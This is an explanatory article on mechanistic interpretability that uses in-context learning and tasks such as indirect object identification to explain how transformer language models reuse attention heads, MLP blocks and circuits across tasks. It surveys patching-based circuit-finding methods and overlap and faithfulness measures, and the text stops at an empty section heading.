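# How language models reuse internal mechanisms across tasks, with in-context learning as the case study

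## What a reused mechanism is and why general-purpose behaviour may depend on it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it transforms an input, and these stay fixed in ordinary use. With the same weights, the model can translate a sentence, add two numbers, label a film review as positive or negative, and continue a pattern that a user has just made up. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside neural networks to find the parts that produce each of these abilities. A reused mechanism is a part or computation that the model uses for more than one task.

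Researchers who examine a model while it performs two different tasks often find that it uses some of the same parts for both. It is less clear how much this overlap explains, because a shared part may do the same job in both tasks or two unrelated jobs. The difference matters for understanding how a model performs tasks it wasn't trained on.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream: every layer takes it as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the vector after layer ℓ as

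h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + … + a(ℓ,J)

where a(ℓ,1) to a(ℓ,J) are the outputs of the layer's J attention heads and m(ℓ) is the output of its MLP block. Because each layer only adds, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier parts have contributed, a point that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat as central to the whole field. An attention head in layer 3 can therefore influence one in layer 20 directly. Whatever one part adds is available to all later parts, in any task.

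Attention heads move information between token positions. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at the current position and at each earlier one, divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key, and uses a softmax function to turn the results into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix and adds the product to the residual stream. The queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, while the values determine what information is moved. The matrices stay the same across prompts, but the attention weights change. If a head's matrices favour earlier copies of the current token, the head will attend to those copies in a poem just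 as it does in computer code.

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block works on one position at a time. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Each entry of the inner vector σ(W₁h + b₁) is a neuron. The neuron's value scales a fixed output vector, and the block adds up these scaled vectors. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLP blocks often transform it or retrieve stored facts. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

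An attention head or a whole MLP block counts as one component. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 components (Gemma 2 2B) and 1,188 (Qwen3 4B). The same models have between 229,376 and 350,208 individual MLP neurons. Whether a study analyzes components or neurons affects how much reuse it finds.

A circuit is a small set of connected parts that is causally responsible for a behaviour. Formally, it is a subgraph of the model's computation whose nodes are components or finer units and whose edges are the routes by which information passes between them. Researchers test whether a circuit is necessary by removing it and checking whether the behaviour is damaged, and whether it is sufficient by replacing all activity outside it with uninformative activity and checking whether the behaviour remains. Few circuits pass both tests strictly while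 staying small, and according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. A "task" here means a set of prompts that a researcher chose to represent it, and a different set may yield a different circuit.

### In-context learning

In-context learning means performing a task from examples or other information in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Its most familiar form is the few-shot prompt, which contains a few input-output pairs and then a new input. Given "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Egypt →", a capable model continues with "Cairo". The prompt doesn't name the task, so only the examples indicate that the output should be the country's capital.

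Todd and colleagues call tasks like the capital-city task abstractive because the answer does not appear in the prompt and must come from information stored in the weights. In an extractive task, the answer is in the prompt and the model only has to retrieve it. One of their extractive tasks is to choose the first item of a list, as in "apple, chair, river → apple; door, cloud, spoon → door; lemon, horse, brick →", where the right continuation is "lemon". The model can complete the list task by copying from the correct position, but the capital-city task needs a further step that converts a country into a city.

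*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses the term much more broadly, to cover any sequence task in which earlier context lowers the loss (the measure of prediction error) on later predictions. By that definition, following an instruction, playing a role, extrapolating a time series and working out what a pronoun refers to are all in-context learning, and few-shot prompting is a narrow subset. Some early studies measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a document than tokens near its start. That measure includes every way context can help, so a mechanism that explains most of the improvement does not necessarily explain few-shot prompting.

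### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test whether a part of a model matters by interfering with it. Ablation removes the part's contribution by setting its output to zero or to an average value. Using the average removes less, because it keeps what the part contributes on every input and removes only what varies between inputs. Activation patching replaces a part's activity in one run with its activity from a run on a different input. It is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, among other names (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

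*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome", and "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris". A common score for the answer is the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus a competitor's (*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, 2026). Suppose the runs gave the following logits (the numbers are invented).

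| Run | "Rome" | "Paris" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum prompt, unaltered | 14.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Eiffel Tower prompt, unaltered | 9.0 | 15.0 | −6.0 |
| Colosseum prompt, head A patched from the Eiffel Tower run | 11.5 | 12.5 | −1.0 |
| Colosseum prompt, head B patched from the Eiffel Tower run | 13.9 | 10.1 | 3.8 |
| Colosseum prompt, head A ablated | 12.0 | 11.0 | 1.0 |

A difference of 4 makes "Rome" about 55 times as probable as "Paris". Patching head A lowers the score by 5, half of the 10 points that separate the two unaltered runs, and makes "Paris" more probable than "Rome". Head A therefore carries much of the information that distinguishes the landmarks, while head B carries almost none. Ablating head A lowers the score by 3. "Rome" is still more probable than "Paris", though by less, because other parts of the model also make it more likely.

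Suppose a head C raises the logits of all city names by the same amount on both prompts. Patching it changes nothing, because its output is the same in both runs, and removing it would not change the logit difference either. Yet without head C, a word that isn't a city name might get a higher logit than "Rome". Patching between closely matched prompts finds parts that respond differently to the two prompts, but it can miss parts that do the same thing in both, which one might expect a general-purpose mechanism to contain.

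Patching one site at a time can also miss a head's contribution. If two heads supply the same information, replacing either one alone may leave the answer unchanged. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* calculates how much can be missed in idealised cases where the output is a cubic polynomial of the activity at the patched sites. With simple connections, single-site patching cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of this class of functions when there are two sites, and 71.4% when there are five. These figures match the share of polynomial terms that multiply activity from different sites, which is three out of ten for two sites. A small patching effect is therefore weaker evidence about a site's role than a large one.

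### Three meanings of reuse

"Reuse" can mean that two tasks share a part, a computation, or an algorithm, each a stronger claim than the one before. A shared part is active and causally important in both tasks. In a shared computation, the part also responds to the same kind of information in both tasks and has the same kind of effect on what follows. A shared algorithm means that both tasks go through the same sequence of steps. Two tasks might share a single computation, such as finding an earlier copy of the current token, and differ in every other step.

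Two tasks can use the same attention head without using the same computation. For example, head 2 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, copies digits that appeared earlier in the text and also helps predict the strings of apparently random characters at the end of some web addresses. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested this with a dataset for each behaviour, ablating every head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating this head did the most damage on both datasets. A researcher who recorded only which heads matter would list it under both tasks and might conclude that the tasks have something in common. The same paper suggests that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two jobs, but this estimate comes from inspecting the patterns most closely associated with each head, which is less direct evidence than ablation. *Successor Heads* (2023)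 describes another case, a head that promotes the next item in an ordered series (as "second" follows "first") and also completes acronyms.

Superposition is a likely reason that one component can serve different tasks. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features, or distinct pieces of information, than its vectors have dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Each component then handles many unrelated features. As Li and Subramani point out, two tasks that depend on different features inside one head or MLP block will inevitably share that component. Ablating a head can therefore show that it is important, but not which of its functions makes it important. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) raises this problem for single-head experiments in general.

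Whether tasks seem to share a mechanism can depend on the size of the units examined. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found one circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama3-8B that accounts for an average of 96% of the model's performance across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. At this level, the four operations seem to share one mechanism. But when the researchers patched individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, they found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and they then treated the neurons as four separate circuits.

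Sometimes, however, a shared part does seem to behave the same way. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that state a task as an instruction with prompts that convey it through examples. On average, 73% of the heads it identified as representing a given task were common to both prompt styles, and those heads produced the same outputs in both. This is evidence of a shared computation, but only across two ways of prompting one task. A head shared between different tasks may well produce different outputs, according to the study.

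The strongest claim can hold without the other two, because a model can perform two tasks through the same sequence of steps using different parts. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports something close to this for six instruction-following tasks. The roles were stable across tasks, with attention heads mostly gathering and routing information and neurons mostly storing it and acting on it, but the particular neurons were partly specific to each task. Counting shared parts would therefore understate how much these tasks have in common, although it overstates the similarity between digit copying and web addresses.

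### Why reuse would matter

General-purpose behaviour may depend on reuse because a trained model has a fixed number of parts, while people can prompt it with an unlimited range of tasks. It cannot have a separate mechanism for each one, but shared operations could cover them all if they combine. For example, ten operations can form a thousand different three-step procedures. The residual stream makes such combinations possible, because later parts of the model can use what earlier parts have added to it, but whether training produces them is an empirical question.

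In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) write that, in the most pessimistic case for interpretability, a model handles every task differently. A complete collection of circuits, one per task, would then be no easier to understand than the model itself. They hope that a fairly small number of task-general building blocks will explain much of a model's behaviour, so that work on one task helps explain others.

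Training might also favour sharing because it saves space in the network. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) considers data in which many sources use the same mechanism, such as the function x² written in several programming languages. A network could represent the function separately for each of K languages, or once for all of them, which would save K − 1 copies. Both designs support the same predictions, so accuracy alone would not push a model with room to spare towards the shared one. The argument is therefore strongest when space is scarce.

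The older idea that generalization arises from shared computation underlies this work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls it a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning. Li and Subramani apply it to in-context learning, which they suggest probably works because a model can use the same retrieval and binding operations (binding links an item to its attributes) in new contexts. Both claims are hypotheses, and the few direct tests are recent. They include *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026).

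A serious rival view is that a model's competence rests on many narrow rules. Nikankin and colleagues argue for this view in the case of arithmetic. One neuron in Llama3-8B becomes active on subtraction prompts whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =", several neurons with different rules each raise the logit of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest. The researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons for each operation to a rule of this sort. They found no procedure resembling the column-by-column method that children learn.

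*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) extends the case to measurements by asking models which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. A crude method that weighs which numeral is larger against which unit is larger fitted the models' preferences better than the general method of converting both quantities to one unit and comparing them. The difference was largest when the quantities were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other. For such pairs of metric lengths, the two crude cues explained 76% of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preference, while the true ratio of the quantities explained only 2%. Altering the model's internal activity along directions that correspond to these cues also shifted its answers more effectively than altering it along the directions that rival explanations proposed.

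A model may use more than one mechanism even for a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) built 32 variants of four standard tasks and tested whether a circuit found on one variant could account for the model's behaviour on another. The circuit did so in fewer than half of the pairs, though the result varied by task. In every pair of arithmetic variants, at least one variant's circuit could account for the model's behaviour on the other.

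Narrow rules can also involve reuse. If 45% of the important neurons for an arithmetic operation are unique to it, the other 55% serve at least one more operation. The two views differ on the size of the reusable pieces, which could be general operations such as "find the matching item and copy what follows", or fragments such as "the answer is between 150 and 180", which help with arithmetic and little else. The views also predict different failures. A general operation should carry over to unfamiliar inputs, while a collection of rules should break down where the rules conflict or none applies, as it does for lengths that are nearly equal.

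However, arithmetic and units of length are common in training data, so a model could have accumulated rules for them during training. In-context learning is a harder test for the rival view because the prompt can define a task that no training text contained, such as an arbitrary code that pairs colours with made-up words. The model cannot have learned a rule specific to that code in advance. Few-shot prompts also let researchers change the task while keeping the format constant, which prevents differences in format from causing spurious differences between circuits.

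This test can be hard to interpret because models sometimes answer correctly even when the examples in the prompt carry random labels. Lampinen and colleagues take this to suggest that the model may often be recovering a task from its training instead of learning a new one. A shared mechanism might then only select among many task-specific ones. The two best-known proposals differ on this point. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it, so they would carry out part of the task. Function vectors are sums of the outputs of certain attention heads. They make a model perform a task when researchers add them to its activations on a prompt without examples, so they appear to trigger a procedure that other parts of the model carry out. Extractive and abstractive tasks help to distinguish the two proposals, because copying can complete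 the list task, where "lemon" is in the prompt, but cannot produce "Cairo".

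## Comparing the circuits of two tasks

The most direct way to look for reuse is to find a circuit for each of two tasks and count the parts the circuits share. The count depends on how researchers find the circuits. Early comparisons used path patching, a refinement of activation patching. This slow method traces a behaviour backwards from the model's answer.

### Path patching

Activation patching can show that a head affects the answer without showing how. A head in layer 9 might raise a word's logit directly, through the vector it adds to the residual stream, or indirectly, by changing where a head in layer 15 attends. Path patching separates these effects. The researcher chooses a sender, usually a single attention head, and a receiver, which is either the logits or a set of later heads, and measures only the effect of the first on the second. Merullo and colleagues describe four runs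 of the model on two prompts, A and B, which differ slightly and have different answers:

1. Run the model on A and store the activity of every part.
2. Do the same for B.
3. Run the model on B again, but give the sender its activity from A. Hold all later parts at their stored B activity except the receiver, which recomputes its output. Store that output.
4. Run the model on B once more with the receiver's new output in place, and measure how the logits change.

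The parts that keep their B activity in the third run cannot pass the change on, so any change that reaches the receiver came from the sender. Merullo and colleagues let the MLP blocks recompute each time, so a "direct" path between two heads can run through MLP blocks.

The researcher starts at the model's output, patching the path from each attention head to the logits and keeping the heads with the largest effects. These heads become the receivers in the next round, in which the researcher looks for earlier heads that influence where the receivers attend (through their queries and keys) or what they move (through their values). The researcher repeats this process until the circuit accounts for the behaviour under study.

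### Two tasks in GPT2-Medium

Merullo and colleagues used this method in 2023 to compare two tasks that have little in common on the surface. In one, indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to name the person who receives something. For example, one prompt begins "Then, Matthew and Robert had a lot of fun at the school" and ends with "Robert gave a ring to", so the next word should be "Matthew". Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small in 2022, and Merullo's team found nearly the same circuit in the larger GPT2-Medium.

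The circuit works by elimination. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13 then add a signal about the repeated name to the residual stream at the end of the prompt. Mover heads attend to names and copy them into the prediction. The signal changes these heads' queries so that they attend less to "Robert" and more to "Matthew". GPT2-Medium also has a negative mover head, 19.1 (layer 19, head 1), that attends to the second "Robert" and lowers its logit. This head had the largest effect of any head on the logit difference between the two names. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on all 1,000 prompts.

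In the other task, Colored Objects, the model has to name the colour of one of three objects. Each prompt contains one solved example and then a new question. In the paper's example, the new question says that on a table "there is a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT2-Medium always answers with one of the three colours in the new question, but it chooses the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three.

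The Colored Objects circuit begins and ends like the IOI circuit. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, and mover heads copy a colour into the prediction. In the middle, the circuit has content-gatherer heads instead of inhibition heads. These attend from the last token to the question, mainly to "pencil" and "color", and steer the mover heads towards the right colour, whereas inhibition heads steer them away from the wrong name. Blocking the content-gatherer heads' attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, close to chance, while blocking randomly chosen heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%.

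Counting the top 2% of heads at each round of path patching, the two circuits share 25 heads. The three inhibition heads and the negative mover head belong only to the IOI circuit, and three content-gatherer heads belong only to the Colored Objects circuit. The usual measure of overlap, intersection over union or the Jaccard index, divides the number of parts in both circuits by the number in either:

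overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 25 / (25 + 4 + 3) = 25/32 ≈ 0.78

GPT2-Medium has 384 heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers. Random sets of 29 and 28 heads would share 29 × 28 / 384 ≈ 2.1 on average, an overlap of about 0.04, so chance cannot explain the result.

However, this pair of tasks is not typical. The researchers chose Colored Objects because they already knew the task well and had noticed that it seemed to need a similar strategy. They found much less overlap with a task about comparing years, where only 4 of the 18 components in that task's circuit also belonged to the Colored Objects circuit.

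### Repairing one circuit with parts of the other

Merullo and colleagues used the four heads that only the IOI circuit uses to test whether the shared parts also work the same way in both tasks. On Colored Objects, the inhibition heads are active but unhelpful. They spread their attention over all three colours, including the right one, and patching them slightly improves the model's score. The negative mover head attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, which often means a head is idle.

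If the inhibition and mover heads form a unit that can choose among any set of options, correcting the attention of the inhibition heads should help the mover heads find the right colour. The researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours, which in the pencil example are black and yellow. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

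The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. A head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to will improve accuracy if researchers make it attend to the wrong answers. The response of the mover heads is more informative, since the researchers did not alter them directly. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Both changes are what we would expect if the heads work as they do in the IOI circuit. This suggests that the inhibition signal has the same effect on the mover heads whether the options are names or colours. If so, the two tasks share a computation as well as components.

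The unaltered model still fails to use that computation on Colored Objects. Merullo and colleagues suspect this is because the content-gatherer heads are in layers 11 to 13, so the information about which object the question concerns may not be complete when the inhibition heads run.

The evidence for shared heads is also weaker in larger models. A preliminary analysis used only the first round of path patching, from heads to logits, and compared the ten most important heads for each task. In GPT2-Large, which has 720 heads, the two lists shared five heads, far more than the average of about 0.14 expected by chance. In GPT2-XL, the largest model in the family with 1,200 heads, the lists shared none, compared with about 0.08 expected by chance.

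Even so, many of the important heads in GPT2-XL were mover heads. Four of the top ten for IOI acted as mover heads on both tasks, and a fifth acted as a negative mover head on both, but none of the five was in the top ten for Colored Objects. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to produce the same result, so two tasks are less likely to depend on exactly the same heads. If so, the tasks could still share an algorithm, but a first-round analysis of ten heads is weak evidence for that.

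### Faster ways to find a circuit

Path patching takes too many runs to be practical for large models, especially when used to find the important edges between components as well as the components themselves. Each edge takes a separate run, and even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the effects of all these patches at once. Let e be the activity that an edge carries, with the value e_clean on the original prompt and e_corr on an altered prompt, and let L be a score such as the logit difference. The attribution score of the edge is

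ΔₑL = (e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ ∂L/∂e_clean

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates how much patching an edge would change the score. It multiplies the change in activity that patching would cause by the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to a small change in that activity. One run on each prompt supplies the activities for every edge, and a single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, supplies all the gradients. EAP then ranks the edges by the absolute value of these estimates and keeps the highest.

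The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly with the edge's activity. Suppose patching would take an edge's activity from 2 to 0 and the gradient at 2 is 0.5. The estimated change is −1. If the score is flat around 2 and drops steeply only near 0, the gradient at 2 is zero and so is the estimate, even though patching might ruin the answer. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that attribution scores explained only 27% of the variance in true patching effects. Yet a rough estimate can be enough to tell important edges from unimportant ones. Averaged over three tasks, the method was better at recovering the edges of hand-traced circuits than a slower automated method that runs the patches.

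Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed the flat spots by averaging the gradient at several points between the two prompts. No sentence lies halfway between "keys" and "key", but one can blend their token vectors. For an edge from part u to part v, the score becomes

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(s′ + (k/m)(s − s′)), for k = 1, …, m

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the original and altered prompts, s and s′ are the token vectors of those prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient with respect to the input of v. Five steps (m = 5) were enough. This method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), made a large difference on subject-verb agreement, where the model must follow "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. The circuits from plain EAP failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed the edge from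 the input to the first MLP block. EAP-IG gave this edge a high score.

### Running one task through another task's circuit

With faster methods, researchers could compare many tasks and add a second measure of similarity. Cross-task faithfulness tests whether the circuit for one task can perform another. The model runs on an original prompt from task A, while every edge outside task B's circuit carries activity from an altered task-A prompt that has a different answer. Only the list of edges comes from task B. If the list covers what task A needs, the model should still give the original answer. The measure is

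F = (M_circuit − M_altered) / (M_original − M_altered)

where M_circuit is the score with the borrowed circuit, and M_original and M_altered are the whole model's scores on the two prompts. In the earlier landmark example, the unaltered runs scored 4 and −6. A borrowed circuit that scored 1 would have a faithfulness of (1 + 6)/(4 + 6) = 0.7. A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none, though values can fall outside this range. Unlike overlap, the measure has a direction, because task B's circuit may perform task A even if task A's circuit cannot perform task B.

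Hanna and colleagues applied both measures to nine tasks in GPT-2 small. For each task, they used the smallest circuit they found that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. Every pair of circuits had a component overlap of roughly 0.25 or more, but edge overlap was often only 0.05 to 0.15. Edge overlap is the stricter test because two circuits can connect the same components differently. Three versions of a task about comparing years stood out on every measure, with component overlaps of at least 0.6 and edge overlaps of about 0.4. The model could also largely perform each of these versions using another's circuit.

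Overall, component overlap correlated strongly with cross-task faithfulness (0.86), but intermediate values of overlap did not predict faithfulness well. The circuit for naming a category (diamonds are gems) and the circuit for naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, while the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two of the year-comparison tasks had a similar overlap, 0.64, but high faithfulness in both directions. The category circuit was much larger than most of the others, which probably helped it perform their tasks.

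Circuit size also affects the overlap itself. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) found that subject-verb agreement used 0.71% of a model's edges on average, while Colored Objects used 3.00%. Two circuits of these sizes would have an overlap of only 0.24 even if the smaller lay entirely inside the larger. Large circuits overlap more by chance. Two random sets that each contain a quarter of a model's components have an expected overlap of about 0.14, which rises to about 0.33 if each contains half.

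The 2025 study tested whether models separate grammatical skills from skills such as reasoning and recalling facts, as the human brain appears to. It covered ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, several times the size of those Merullo's team examined. The median edge overlap between two tasks was 0.11. The overlap among IOI, Colored Objects and a task about which box holds an object averaged 0.27, so Merullo's pair still belonged to an unusually similar group. But the group stood out much less when the researchers ran the tasks through one another's circuits.

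The results on the study's main question also differed between the two measures. The circuits for grammatical tasks did not overlap much more with one another than with those for the other tasks, but they were better at performing one another's tasks, and the two kinds of task formed separate clusters by cross-task faithfulness. Even between tasks of the same kind, though, the median faithfulness was only 0.11 to 0.14. Hanna and colleagues regard cross-task faithfulness as a valid measure of similarity because it gives more weight to the parts of a circuit that matter most for a task, while overlap counts every part equally.

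Circuits might also overlap because the prompts use the same words. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, varied the wording and the task separately. Their models calculated expressions such as "2 * 1 + 3", calculated the same expressions written in words, or spelled the expressions out without calculating them. The two calculation circuits were relatively similar despite the different notation. The circuits for calculating an expression and for spelling it out were not markedly similar, although the model saw the same expression in both tasks. Similarity therefore depended more on the task than on the symbols in the prompt.

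The rule for choosing edges also affected these results. When Kisako and colleagues kept the top 2.5% of edges for every task, the spelling-out circuit in Llama-3.1-8B could also calculate reasonably well, which they attribute to surplus edges. The tasks separated more clearly when each circuit kept only as many edges as its own task needed.

### Continuing sequences and editing strings

It is easier to say what the shared parts do when the tasks are more closely related. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) studied how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. One prompt lists people born in February, March and April, and stops where the next person's month should come. Four attention heads (0.1, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1) and several MLP blocks were important for all three kinds of sequence. Removing head 0.1 lowered the score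 by 44% for numerals, 79% for number words and 52% for months, and removing head 4.4 lowered it by 33%, 34% and 73%. Removing head 7.11 or head 9.1 lowered it by 28% to 45%.

Among these parts, head 4.4 links neighbouring members of an ordered sequence. In a prompt with months in order and numerals out of order, it attended from month to month but not from numeral to numeral. Head 7.11 brings this information to the last token, and head 9.1 attends to the latest member and promotes its successor. For most prompts, the right answer became the model's top prediction only after the MLP block in layer 9. The heads had similar roles in all three tasks, which is fairly strong evidence for a shared computation, though the tasks are so similar that they could be called a single task with three vocabularies.

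Lan and colleagues found heads with similar roles in Llama-2-7B and tested whether other tasks also depend on them. Removing the heads in any one of the three sequence circuits made the model fail on 92–100% of two-digit additions and subtractions, whereas removing random heads made it fail on 20–33%. Sequence continuation and arithmetic therefore seem to depend on some of the same heads. The other prompts also involved numbers or sequences, so the experiment cannot show whether removing these heads would damage unrelated abilities.

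In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small model of 58 million parameters on ten string-editing operations and found a circuit of individual neurons for each. The copy circuit scored 0.64 out of 1 on the swap task, which exchanges the first and last items of a string, but this score is misleading because the circuit was still copying. Swapping A B C D gives D B C A, which matches the original string in the two middle positions. On the positions where the two operations require different outputs, the copy circuit scored 0.01. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more than most (0.36 to 0.42, against 0.20 to 0.30 for most pairs), but they were worse than other circuits at performing one another's tasks.

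In the same study, Mondorf and colleagues found some evidence that circuits can be combined. Neither the circuit for repeating a whole string nor the circuit for reversing one could perform "echo", which repeats only the last item, but a circuit containing the neurons of both got 78% of echo strings right. They take this as a sign of some modularity, though they can only suggest why it works. The model had also learned echo along with the other operations during training.

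### What overlap cannot show

A high overlap does not show that two circuits compute the same thing, because the few parts that differ may be essential. Hanna and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with two circuits for the same task, IOI, in GPT-2 small. An EAP circuit contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-traced circuit but recovered none of the model's performance. Nor does a low overlap prove that two circuits are independent, since, as Kisako and colleagues point out, a few shared edges may account for much of the model's performance on several tasks.

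*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares 136 pairs of variants of standard tasks and shows that edge overlap barely distinguishes pairs where each circuit works on the other variant from pairs where only one does. The median overlap was 0.54 in the first group and 0.55 in the second. It was 0.45 where neither circuit worked on the other variant.

Running one task through another task's circuit is a better test, but a circuit that performs two tasks may contain a separate mechanism for each. The same study mixed addition prompts with prompts about which object is in which box and searched for one circuit for both. That circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, although the separate circuits for these tasks scored −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's prompts. Only 28% of the edges in the mixed circuit came from both separate circuits,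 while 70% came from one of them. To find out whether a shared part does the same thing in both tasks, researchers have to examine what it responds to and what it changes, as Merullo's and Lan's teams did.

The overlap between two tasks' circuits also needs to be compared with the overlap between unrelated tasks. In the 2025 study by Hanna and colleagues, every circuit included every MLP block, so any two tasks would share some components. Li and Subramani found component overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 between all the tasks they compared in Gemma-2 models, so the 0.78 overlap between IOI and Colored Objects is hard to interpret without that baseline.

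## Testing whether shared components are specific to the tasks that share them

A component essential to two tasks may be essential to every task. In 2026, Li and Subramani tested for this by checking whether removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task more than removing a different task's circuit. They also checked whether a task has a stable circuit, since a model might use different parts from one example to the next.

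### Six tasks and two sizes of unit

The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic (such as "true and (false or true)"), indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a short passage, and two sets of multiple-choice science exam questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. The main experiments used five models with up to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B. For each task, the researchers used 1,000 examples to find circuits and another 200 to measure accuracy after ablation.

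Most circuit searches average each part's score over a task's examples. Li and Subramani instead found a separate circuit for each example by keeping the highest-scoring 10% of parts. They then defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They did this once with components and once with individual MLP neurons.

They also ran every search with both EAP-IG, the averaged-gradient method described in the previous section, and another attribution method called relevance patching (RelP). RelP multiplies the same change in activity that EAP-IG uses by a modified gradient. To calculate this gradient, RelP treats the attention weights as constants and replaces each curved activation function with a straight line through the origin.

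The altered prompts limit what these circuits can contain. In the three multiple-choice tasks, the altered prompt asks the same question but lists the answers in a different order. The search is therefore more likely to find parts that track the position of the right answer, and it may miss parts that supply the scientific fact.

### Reuse, necessity and the specificity gap

Let Cᵢ be the circuit for example i, and let S be the circuit for the whole task. Within-task reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit:

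reuse = (1/n) Σᵢ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

If each example's circuit were a random tenth of the model, practically no part would appear in half of the 1,000 examples, so S would be empty and reuse would be zero.

Removing many parts damages a model even if those parts have nothing to do with the task. The necessity measure corrects for this with a random control set, drawn from outside the circuit, that has the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks:

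necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without S) / accuracy of the intact model

The specificity gap compares a task's own circuit with the circuits of the other five tasks. If Δ(A, B) is the fall in accuracy on task A after the removal of task B's circuit, then

gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − (1/5) Σ Δ(A, B), summed over the five other tasks B

The table below works through the gap for addition with invented accuracies.

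| Circuit removed | Addition accuracy, component circuits | Addition accuracy, neuron circuits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Addition | 20% | 20% |
| Boolean logic | 25% | 70% |
| IOI | 30% | 60% |
| Object colours | 15% | 65% |
| ARC Easy | 20% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge | 35% | 80% |

Removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy by 70 points in both columns. In the component column, removing the other circuits lowers it by 65, 60, 75, 70 and 55 points, an average of 65, so the gap is only 5 points. In the neuron column, removing the other circuits lowers it by an average of 20 points, so the gap is 50 points. If removing a random control set left accuracy at 65%, the addition circuit would have a necessity of (65 − 20)/90 = 0.5 in both columns, so necessity alone would not distinguish them.

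### Stable components and task-specific neurons

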